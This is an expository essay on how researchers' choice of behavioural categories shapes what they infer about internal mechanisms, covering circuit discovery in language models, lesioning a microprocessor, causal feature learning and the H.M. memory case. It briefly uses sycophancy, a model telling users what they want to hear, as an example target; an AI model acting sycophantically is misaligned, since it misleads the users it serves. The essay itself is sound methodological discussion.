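# How the choice of behavioural categories affects inference about internal mechanisms

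## How researchers infer a mechanism from behaviour

Neuroscientists, psychologists and people who study artificial neural networks all pick out something a system does, find a way to measure it, and then look inside the system for the parts responsible. A *mechanism* is those parts together with the interactions through which they produce the behaviour. Examples are the connected neurons that drive a songbird's singing and the few dozen connections that let a language model finish a sentence correctly. This practice is old in the study of brains, and in the study of neural networks it is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

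Researchers have to define a behaviour before they can look for what produces it. To do so, they use a *behavioural category*, a rule that counts different episodes as instances of the same thing. "Freezing" covers the occasions on which a rat goes still after a tone that it has learned to associate with a shock. "Sycophancy" covers the replies in which a language model tells users what they want to hear. Researchers could define either category differently, for instance by separating flattery from giving in to a user's wrong answer. Their definition affects which parts of the animal or model they identify as the mechanism, because they look for parts that make a difference to the behaviour as they have defined it.

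### From a named behaviour to a credited part

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure for language models into three steps, based on how several earlier groups had worked. Researchers first choose a behaviour, assemble a dataset that elicits it and fix a metric. They then decide what will count as a part of the network. Finally, they alter each part in turn and discard those whose alteration doesn't affect the metric. *MechRL* (2026) still presents these steps as the standard workflow.

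Their worked case comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who studied GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model from OpenAI. Given the words "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with 18, 19 or some larger two-digit number, and not with 17 or anything below it. The category, "Greater-Than", needs an *operationalisation*: the concrete procedure that detects and scores the behaviour. Here it is a set of such sentences and a number,

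$$\text{score} = \sum_{y>17} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\le 17} p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the ending $y$. The score approaches 1 as the model puts all its probability on later years. In a fear experiment the operationalisation might be a tone, a camera and a rule that a rat is freezing if nothing but its breathing moves for a full second.

Conmy and colleagues mention in a footnote that they use "behavior" and "task" interchangeably. This matters little for Greater-Than, because the sentences cover nearly everything the name means. But a test for "fear" or "sycophancy" can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. By the one-second test, a rat resting quietly in its cage would count as afraid. On many sycophancy tests, a model that drops its answer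 when the user objects would count as sycophantic, even when the user was right.

The second step is to choose the *granularity*, which is how finely a description divides the system (or the behaviour) into units. A researcher can treat GPT-2 Small as a graph of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately, or as a far larger graph of individual neurons. The choice affects what the researcher finds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which analysts excluded the individually selective neurons and could still read task variables from the remaining neurons taken together. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would have attributed this information to the selective ones and missed that the others also carried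 it.

Once researchers have a behavioural score and a list of parts, the easiest next step is to record the parts' activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a label from a system's internal activity. Researchers have used probes to ask whether a language model's activations hold the length of a sentence or its syntactic categories, and similar classifiers read the category of a viewed object from activity in the human visual system. A related tool is the *direction*, a vector that separates cases with a behaviour from cases without it in a space where each neuron's activity is one axis. In the motor cortex of a mouse about to move, such a vector might separate trials that end in one movement from trials that end in another. In a language model, it might separate sycophantic replies from frank ones, and researchers can add it to the model's activity to push the replies one way.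 Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that the field formally defines features, the basic units of what a network represents, as directions of this kind.

Neither tool shows that the system uses the information a researcher decodes. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can decode visual category from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

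Researchers therefore intervene on components of the system. *Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's activity to see how behaviour changes; a lesion is the biological counterpart. In a language model, the researcher may set an attention head's output to zero or to its average over the dataset. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activity with the activity it had on another input. For the Greater-Than task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien took the replacement activity from a second set of sentences, written to give the model no reason to avoid any particular ending. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes patching in both directions. If activity from the altered sentence is put into an ordinary run and the score drops, the component looks necessary. If activity from the ordinary sentence is put into an altered run and the score recovers, the component carries enough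 information to restore the behaviour. There is no exact equivalent in brains. The closest method is to tag the neurons that fired during one experience and reactivate them with light during another.

The components and connections that remain after pruning form a *circuit*, which researchers claim produces the behaviour. In a brain, a circuit is a set of connected neurons that plays this role. Hu and colleagues describe one in mice, where neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres hold a planned movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. This suggests that either hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

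*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the best circuit in a network as the smallest set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour when the researcher ablates all the others. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it preserves that behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It tries cutting each connection in turn and measures how much the cut increases the KL divergence (a standard measure of distance between probability distributions) between the full network's predictions and the pruned network's. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, the cut is permanent. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections and recovered all five types of component that earlier researchers had found by hand.

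The choice of behavioural category affects the whole procedure. ACDC averages the divergence over sentences the researcher chose and takes the replacement activity from a contrast set the researcher also chose, so a different pair of datasets would change what "stays the same" means. ACDC and the agent in *MechRL* automate only the third step, and *MechRL* fixes the first two once per behaviour. Conmy and colleagues describe researchers going back to adjust the dataset or the granularity until the explanation satisfies them. This is sensible, but it makes the method depend partly on the researcher's satisfaction.

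Inferring what a part does is the least secure step. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing immediately, while permanently destroying it causes a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disturbance that sudden silencing causes in downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary across inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish *causal relevance* (changing this part changes the behaviour) from *causal role* (the operation that the part performs). An ablation establishes causal relevance but is consistent with several causal roles.

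### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

Philosophers of science also define mechanisms in terms of the behaviour they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many of them now accept, in which a mechanism *for* a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The principle that every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon is sometimes called Glennan's Law, after the philosopher Stuart Glennan, although Stuart Kauffman stated it first.

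Relevance to the phenomenon being explained decides what lies inside a mechanism and what lies outside. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, examines ways of drawing the boundary without reference to the phenomenon and finds them inadequate. Natural borders such as cell membranes do not reliably mark the boundary. The mechanism of muscle contraction, for example, includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre, and the fibre does many things besides contracting. Grouping parts by how strongly they interact requires researchers to choose a threshold, and the group may still include background conditions.

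Carl Craver's proposal, *mutual manipulability*, is the closest to what experimenters do. It counts a part as belonging to the mechanism if the part lies within the system, changing the part's activity changes the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon changes the part's activity. For example, neurons in a rat's brain would belong to the mechanism for freezing if silencing them stopped the rat from freezing and making the rat freeze caused them to fire. Kaiser objects to the requirement that parts lie within the system, and reports a dispute over whether the test picks out anything beyond ordinary causation. Both interventions refer to the phenomenon, so applying the test requires a rule for when the phenomenon has changed. If the rat creeps along the wall once the neurons are silenced, whether they count as part of the mechanism depends on whether creeping is classified as freezing.

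The way researchers describe a phenomenon can also narrow the search for a mechanism before any experiment starts. Craver and Lindley Darden observe that when researchers use their field's own vocabulary, they can draw on parts and activities that people in the field already accept. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson noted that findings about a mechanism can in turn force researchers to "reconstitute the phenomenon", or redescribe what they had set out to explain.

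Some philosophers, such as Bechtel, argue that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms, and that mechanisms as bounded entities do not exist. Kaiser replies on behalf of realists that scientists' interests determine which phenomenon they pick, but that once the phenomenon is specific enough, which parts are responsible for it is a matter of fact. The reply seems sound, but it depends on the phenomenon being specific enough, and "freezing" without a threshold is not, nor is "sycophancy" without a test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also requires every mechanistic explanation to be relative to a distribution of examples as well as to a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accordingly gives the study of behaviour the separate task of finding targets and cataloguing what about them needs explaining, though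 researchers disagree about whether that work should come first.

### Three video games on a known chip

Researchers who infer a mechanism in the brain cannot check it against the true one. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) avoided this problem with a thought experiment about computers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those without a picture share damage to the video card, but still does not understand how computers work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version by applying the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari game console.

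Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and fetches the next. Those circuits include adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A group called Visual6502 photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and wire.

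The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. They then started each game and counted the function as lost if the system did not draw the first frame.

| Games lost after the lesion | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
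| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording found 186 transistors that were each necessary for one game and dispensable for the other two, which in a brain would look like specialisation. They raise the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor" but call the finding "grossly misleading". A transistor does the same job whatever program is running, for instance as part of an adder or a register, and the games differ in the instructions they send through it. Suppose that, in the moments after switching on, only Donkey Kong's code happens to use an operation that the lesion disrupts. The lesion then stops Donkey Kong and spares the other two games. If a fourth game used the same operation, the transistor would turn out to be necessary for two games. Jonas and Kording think the pattern is unlikely to generalise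 beyond the games tested.

The lesion result does show that Donkey Kong depends on the transistor, and by Craver's test the transistor plausibly belongs to the mechanism for drawing the game's first frame. It does not show that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. Drawing that conclusion mistakes causal relevance for causal role, and the categories make this mistake easy because game titles are the only terms they provide for describing a role.

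Recording the transistors' activity worked little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording show are not directly involved in setting it. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. In Pitfall, it showed no influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps intermediate results, on the registers, although that influence exists in the real chip.

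Jonas and Kording write that if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step, lesions could have identified the transistors needed for that operation. If they had controlled the exact code running at each moment, they could also have tied each failure to an instruction. A better description of the chip's behaviour would therefore have used categories such as "adds two numbers" or "stores a value". A transistor whose lesion spoiled every addition and nothing else would be part of an adder, whichever game the chip was running.

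Those categories are hard to choose without already knowing something about the mechanism. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders had they known that the chip contains them, but neuroscientists seldom know in advance what to look for in a brain. They also consider it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to devise behaviours that engage only one aspect of a brain. They concede that the analogy has limits, since brains can reassign functions after damage, and brain regions may be more modular than the chip, in which case lesions would mislead less. But isolating a function through behaviour is hardly easier in a brain than in the chip, because even a simple laboratory task draws on attention and several senses at once.

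Jonas and Kording made several choices before they forced the first transistor on, and no lesion could correct them. They grouped everything the chip does while running a game under the game's title. They treated the whole start-up as one unit of time, although the chip begins a new instruction every few clock cycles. They scored only whether the first frame appeared, so a game that drew one frame and then crashed would have counted as unharmed. They tested three programs starting up, with no joystick and no player. And by attaching the label "Donkey Kong" to a transistor, they assumed that something in the chip might correspond to that label.

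## How grouping outcomes determines which internal states are told apart

Under Jonas and Kording's first-frame test, a lesion that stopped the chip at once and one that sent it into an endless loop would both have counted as a lost game, so the two transistors would have been put in the same group. Mathematics from causal feature learning, a method for building causal variables out of raw measurements, describes this effect exactly. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed the method in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* for images that trigger a behaviour. They write that the framework applies equally to any fine-grained variables that someone can manipulate, including neural recordings, so it also covers the internal states of a brain or a network.

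### Grouping states by their effects

Let $x$ be an internal state, such as a pattern of activity across some neurons, and let $T$ be the behaviour, with one value for each category. $P(T \mid x)$ is the probability of each behaviour when $x$ arises naturally. $P(T \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ is its probability when an experimenter forces the system into $x$ and leaves everything else alone. The two can differ because a state can predict a behaviour without causing it. For example, hunger might both produce a pattern of activity in an animal and make the animal walk. The pattern would then predict walking, but forcing the pattern would not make the animal walk.

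Two states belong to the same causal class when forcing either one gives the same probabilities:

$$x_1 \sim_T x_2 \iff P(T=t \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1)) = P(T=t \mid \mathrm{do}(x_2)) \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Together the classes form the *causal partition*. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behaviour comes after the state and that the state does not contain the behaviour. The second assumption rules out, for instance, counting leg movement as an internal cause of walking.

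The definition depends on $T$, and so on the researcher's behavioural categories. Suppose the researcher merges some of them into a coarser variable $S$. Each value $s$ of $S$ is a set of old categories, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

$$P(S=s \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_{t \in s} P(T=t \mid \mathrm{do}(x)).$$

If two states agree on every term, they agree on the sum, so states that share a class under $T$ also share one under $S$. Merging outcomes can therefore merge internal classes but never split one. States that share a class under $S$ may still be in different classes under $T$, because different terms can add up to the same total. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) uses this sum in an algorithm that goes through every way of merging the outcomes and computes the corresponding grouping of causes.

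This example has four internal states of a rat's brain and three things the rat might do. Rats do sometimes dart instead of freezing, but the numbers are invented.

| Forced state | Freeze | Dart | Walk | Freeze or dart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With three categories, all four states differ. If a researcher scores only "freeze or not", states b, c and d all have a 0.1 chance of freezing, so the partition is {a}, {b, c, d}. If the researcher scores "defensive or not", counting both freezing and darting as defensive, the partition is {a, b}, {c}, {d}. This coding has two outcomes but gives three classes because the rule groups states by their probability of producing a defensive response, not by their most frequent outcome.

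A laboratory that scored freezing would report that b is interchangeable with c and d, while one that scored defensive behaviour would report that b is interchangeable with a. Each would be right about the variable it scored, but more trials scored the same way would not reveal the other laboratory's grouping. Pooling the two laboratories' scores would distinguish all four states, because the probabilities of "freeze" and "freeze or dart" together determine all three columns.

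Suppose that a group of neurons switches the brain between b and c. Silencing these neurons would turn most darts into walks, but the freezing score would not change. The first laboratory would therefore leave the neurons out of the mechanism, which would be correct for freezing but wrong for how the rat chooses its response to the tone.

### Exact and approximate sameness

States b, c and d merge only because each has exactly a 0.1 chance of freezing. In real data the chances might be 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the exact rule would keep the states separate. Chalupka and colleagues point out that almost all possible systems have no coarser pair of cause and effect variables. Under the exact rule, then, merging outcomes usually doesn't merge any internal classes.

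In practice, researchers also merge states that they can't distinguish with the trials they have. Coarser outcomes make this more likely, because combining categories never increases the usual distances between two probability distributions, including the KL divergence that ACDC uses. Ten trials of each state would usually be enough to distinguish b, which leads to darting with probability 0.8, from c, which does so with probability 0.1. Distinguishing a 0.10 chance of freezing from a 0.12 chance would take several thousand trials of each.

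Approximate equality also doesn't sort probabilities into well-defined groups. A probability of 0.10 may count as equal to 0.15, and 0.15 as equal to 0.20, even though 0.10 and 0.20 clearly differ. The boundaries between groups therefore depend on the threshold and the clustering method. Chalupka and colleagues merge their clusters using a threshold on the KL divergence, and they remark that when only a few clusters remain, grouping them by hand works best in practice.

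A simulated experiment tested the method on 100 neurons. The states to be grouped were images, and the outcome was neural activity. An image with a horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and an image with a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the images and fired in a separate rhythm about half the time. From 10,000 images, the algorithm recovered four classes of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and four classes of response. It did not separate responses by the rhythm that was unrelated to the images, as ordinary clustering of the activity would have done.

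In this simulation, scoring only "pulse or no pulse" sorts the images by the horizontal bar, and scoring only "rhythm or no rhythm" sorts them by the vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues take coarse variables that do not interact as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms, because most systems cannot be simplified this way. So a researcher can learn something by coding the same behaviour in several ways and seeing how the partitions change. However, the test was easy. They built the data set with equal numbers of each kind of image, which required knowing in advance which features mattered.

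There is also some evidence from real data on winds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. In a study listed on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, the method identified El Niño and La Niña without any record of past occurrences. Clustering the temperatures alone, or the temperatures and winds jointly, did not find El Niño. Grouping states by their relation to something else can therefore give different categories from grouping them by resemblance. However, nobody can experiment on Pacific winds, and the study discusses how far a causal reading is justified.

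### What recordings can contribute

Most data on brains come from recordings, which give $P(T \mid x)$ rather than $P(T \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$. Researchers can still group states by the behaviour they predict, which yields an *observational partition*. The causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues states that, among the systems they consider that produce a given observational partition, almost all have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. Recordings may therefore split one causal class into several observational classes, but in general an observational class does not contain states from different causal classes.

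In their example, the extra divisions come from a hidden factor that puts a vertical bar in an image and also makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely directly. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, so the observational classes separate images by both. Adding a vertical bar by hand doesn't change the behaviour, so the interventional classes separate images only by the horizontal bar. The theorem lets an experimenter test one image from each observational class and merge the classes whose images have the same effect.

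The procedure for learning the coarsening from observational data still needs one intervention per class, so *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) overstates the result when it summarises it as a proof that researchers can learn the coarsening from observational and not experimental data. The labels the procedure produced were also not sufficient by themselves. When Chalupka and colleagues trained a network on such labels and used it to redraw images to switch the behaviour on or off, it failed almost 40% of the time. After twenty rounds of further experiments, it failed about 6% of the time.

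"Almost all" is also a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. Such exceptions can still be common in systems that hold something steady. A thermostat raises the heating as the weather gets colder, so recordings show the room at 20 degrees at every level of heating. An observer would put all the levels in one class, even though forcing the heating up on a mild day would make the room hot. Brains regulate many quantities, and the later components of a language model partly compensate for damage to earlier ones. Two internal states that predict the same behaviour may therefore affect it differently, with something else usually cancelling the difference. Under the theorem, this cancellation counts as a coincidence, but in a system with hidden common causes, an exact match between two predictions is also a coincidence unless something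 in the system produces it.

### Aggregates with no definite effect

A causal class has a definite effect on $T$ by construction. Researchers often start instead with aggregates that were not constructed this way, such as the average activity of a brain region or the total score on a questionnaire. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it.

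| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium gives the patient either a 0.1 or a 0.8 chance of heart disease, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. The proportions they assume imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so the treatment might help or harm. The rate would be about 0.61 among people whose total is medium without treatment, but neither sort of treated patient has that risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention an *ambiguous manipulation*.

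A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because a trial of one drug would produce one number and no sign that another drug with the same effect on the total might produce a very different one. Spirtes and Scheines think a researcher could honestly report the whole range of effects, weight the possibilities by prior beliefs, or answer "can't tell". Giving a single figure without qualification would be misleading.

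Whether an aggregate is ambiguous depends on the outcome. In a second version of the case, the chance of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a different disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low. Medium total cholesterol is still ambiguous for that disease.

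The same thing can happen when researchers carry an internal category from one behavioural study to another. The laboratory that scored freezing had good reason to treat b, c and d as one "non-freezing state". If a second laboratory used that category to study defensive behaviour, forcing the brain into the non-freezing state would produce defensive behaviour with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.55, depending on which of the three states the stimulation reached. Two careful experiments could therefore give different results without any measurement error.

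Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, raises the same worry about real categories. Brain imaging measures thousands of tiny regions, which researchers cluster into larger ones before looking for causal relations. These clusters may mix regions with different functions. Personality traits such as extraversion may likewise be mixtures. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, add that ill-defined variables can mislead standard algorithms that search data for causal structure. They propose detecting such variables by representing the data as statistically independent components.

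### Rules for choosing variables

Philosophers have looked for general rules that would exclude bad variables. James Woodward observes that many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system when researchers describe it with different variables, and he assumes that some choices of variables are better than others. He works within interventionism, the view that $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probability.

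*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes to him, among others, the criterion that interventions on a variable should be well defined. Total cholesterol fails this criterion in the first version of the case. He also favours variables whose relations are stable, meaning they still hold when background conditions change. A link between certain neurons and freezing that held only in one type of cage would do badly by this criterion. Variables must also be distinct, since, as Chalupka and colleagues note, $x$ and $2x$ cannot be two separate causes. For the same reason, seconds spent freezing and the percentage of a fixed session spent freezing are one variable.

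A further criterion, *proportionality*, comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo and concerns how specific a cause should be. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie pecks at anything red and at nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet piece of food, Yablo says she does so because it is red, not because it is scarlet. Scarlet is too specific, because she would also have pecked at crimson food. "Brightly coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored bright green food. Red covers every case in which she pecks and is specific enough to guarantee that she does. Woodward's 2010 version requires the cause variable to convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would take each of its values, and no other information.

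*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that Yablo's proportionality and causal feature learning are nearly equivalent. Grouping all hues from 0 to 360 degrees by $P(\text{peck} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{hue}))$ gives two classes, red and not red. In general, the proportional cause is the coarsest grouping in which every class has a definite effect. This grouping is the causal partition when all the candidate groupings divide up the same set of states.

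Proportionality therefore fits the cause to a given effect. If the experimenter had recorded the force of each peck, and Sophie had pecked harder at scarlet, scarlet would have needed its own class. For the rat, "a or not a" is the proportional cause of freezing, and the three-way division {a, b}, {c}, {d} is the proportional cause of defensive behaviour. Researchers can use proportionality to choose between these divisions only after they have chosen the behavioural variable.

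Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism puts no effective constraints on variables, and so either fails to prefer high-level explanations or recommends ones that are too abstract. Suppose someone explains Sophie's pecking with a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Each value determines whether she pecks, and the variable conveys nothing superfluous, so it seems to satisfy Woodward's condition as well as "red or not red" does. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that the claim about red is more informative, because it entails the claim about scarlet and cyan but is not entailed by it.

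That reply works for scarlet and cyan, but Franklin-Hall has a second case. Suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her. Then "red food or tickling" covers more of her pecking than "red food" does, so by the same reasoning it should be the better variable, which few people would accept. The paper answers that proportionality is relative to a chosen space of possibilities. "Red food or tickling" is the proportional variable if the space includes tickling, and "red food" is if the space includes only colours. This is coherent, but it leaves much of Franklin-Hall's complaint unanswered, because the choice of space determines which variable is better and has to be made before the criterion can be applied.

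### Two descriptions of one system

Merging categories discards information. Spirtes shows that the choice of variables affects causal conclusions even when nothing is lost. He describes two particles on a line that do not influence each other, with positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and then redescribes them with

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

Anyone who knows $C$ and $D$ can calculate $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the two descriptions have the same content. But they differ in what counts as intervening on one thing, because changing a single variable in one description changes both variables in the other. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then $C$ is 7 and $D$ is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes $C$ to 3 and $D$ to 6. Similarly, changing $C$ while keeping $D$ fixed means moving both particles.

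The positions in Spirtes's example are independent, but $C$ and $D$ have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and they have no common cause. In a second example, $A$ affects $B$ but not the reverse. When Spirtes translates this system into mixed variables and lets it settle, each new variable depends on the other.

Spirtes argues that separation in space, which might justify treating the positions of particles as the real variables, seldom helps to identify the variables in psychology or biology. IQ and an authoritarian personality are not in different parts of space, and people who administer a drug or a therapy rarely know which variables they are changing. A similar problem arises in neural networks. Setting one neuron to zero changes every direction to which that neuron contributes, and moving the activity along one direction usually changes many neurons. Whether an ablation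 removes one thing or several therefore depends on whether the researcher treats neurons or directions as the variables.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. "Grue" is a colour word invented by Nelson Goodman. It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Someone brought up with such words could describe the world as completely as an English speaker. Eberhardt takes Spirtes's case to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help to select one. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing, but what an experimenter can manipulate depends partly on the available tools,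 and a simple description may be one that suits those tools.

Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, but later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) examines that change. Whether causation is relative in this way matters little for the rat, for the reason Kaiser gave about mechanisms: "freeze or not" is specific enough to determine whether b and c have the same effect.

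### Limits of the formalism

The mathematics shows what follows from a choice of $T$, but not which $T$ to choose. A researcher who only wants to prevent freezing does not need to distinguish b from c, but one who wants to know how the brain selects a response does.

Chalupka and colleagues offer a rule for grouping outcomes as well as causes. Two outcomes belong together if, under every intervention, one is as likely as the other. But the result depends on the interventions. If experimenters could force the rat's brain only into a and d, darting and walking would be equally likely in each state (0.1 each in a, 0.45 each in d), and the rule would merge them. Adding b or c would separate them again. The rule also requires equal probabilities, not just a constant ratio. If darting were always twice as likely as walking, the rule would keep the two apart, although experimenters could learn nothing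 about the rat's internal state from which of the two it did. No rule can group outcomes that the animal had no chance to produce in the experiment.

The interventions are hard to carry out. Thirty neurons that are each either on or off have more than a billion joint states, and an experimenter using light to control tagged cells can produce very few of them. Activation patching comes closer to $\mathrm{do}(x)$, since a researcher can set an artificial network's activations exactly and repeat the run. But there are too many states to try them all, and some that a researcher can force might never occur in normal operation. The algorithm of Chalupka and colleagues fills the gaps by assuming that similar states have similar effects, which is false near a threshold where a tiny change in activity makes a still animal flee.

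Chalupka and colleagues' method also requires that the raw measurements do not lump together states with different effects. An electrode that adds up the spikes of two neighbouring cells, one promoting freezing and the other suppressing it, would violate this requirement, as does a test for total cholesterol. They say that what happens in such cases is an open question.

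## Broad labels that combine several mechanisms

A broad label can lead researchers to mistake several mechanisms for one when it covers cases that a brain or a network produces in different ways. If they average over all the cases and then look for the parts responsible, they get one structure and can't tell from the procedure that it combines several. The best-known correction of such an error concerns memory.

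### Patient H.M. and the division of memory

For much of the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers believed that memory was spread widely across the brain. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this view rested partly on Karl Lashley's work, which suggested that memory depended more on how much cortex an animal lost than on which part. A broad test could produce this result by itself, because if a task draws on several capacities that depend on different areas, a large lesion almost anywhere will impair at least one of them.

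In the 1950s, surgeons removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison (H.M.), a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. *Memory, modelling and Marr* describes how he could afterwards hold information for a few minutes but could not form long-term memories. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he also did not recognise the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom.

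H.M. could still learn skills, which suggests that memory is not a single capacity. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see the page and his arm only in a mirror. He improved over three days. Yet *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* reports that on each day he had no memory of the task and did not even find it familiar.

The operation had therefore removed something necessary for remembering the sessions but not for improving at drawing. If Milner had averaged H.M.'s results on recall and drawing into one learning score, his memory would have seemed moderately poor, and the temporal lobes would have seemed moderately important for memory.

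At first, researchers kept the category whole. *Learning to remember* explains that they regarded motor memory as a special, less cognitive form, so an exception for drawing seemed to matter little. Later studies found that amnesic patients also kept many perceptual and cognitive skills. Larry Squire then proposed an influential division between explicit and implicit memory, which *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia* summarises. Explicit memory is the conscious recollection of facts and events, and it relies heavily on the medial temporal lobe. Implicit memory can be seen only in performance. It includes procedural memory, which covers skills and habits and seems to rely mainly on the striatum and cerebellum.

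The broad category also confused animal research. Early attempts to reproduce H.M.'s amnesia in monkeys and rats largely failed because animals with hippocampal damage could still learn. One plausible reason is that many of the tests measured kinds of learning that were also intact in H.M.

Mort Mishkin reported a successful monkey model in 1978, after removing the amygdala and hippocampus together. But the name of this lesion was also too broad. In *Quality Controls*, Murray (2024) recalls that surgeons at the time had to cut through the underlying rhinal cortex to reach those structures. When she and her colleagues removed only that cortex, the monkeys did very badly on the same memory test. Later lesions that destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus but spared the cortex confirmed that the loss of the rhinal cortex had caused the whole impairment.

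The line between explicit and implicit memory is disputed. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the task and could use them while he drew. It concludes that his case does not support a division between knowledge and skill. Another difficulty, raised in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, is that the implicit process that corrects people's reaching movements works against them when a mirror reverses what they see, so it is unclear how H.M. improved. His case still shows that a person can benefit from practice without remembering it, but not that all forms of implicit memory share one mechanism.

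### One circuit from two tasks

Milner could discover the division because she tested drawing separately. The usual search for a circuit in a language model has no such step. It averages the estimated effect $s(e; x_i)$ of ablating each connection, or edge, $e$ over all $n$ examples,

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i),$$

and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Suppose that half of the examples depend on one edge and half on another, each with an effect of 1. Both edges average 0.5, both probably stay, and the resulting circuit handles every example. An edge that only 2% of the examples need averages 0.02 and will probably drop out.

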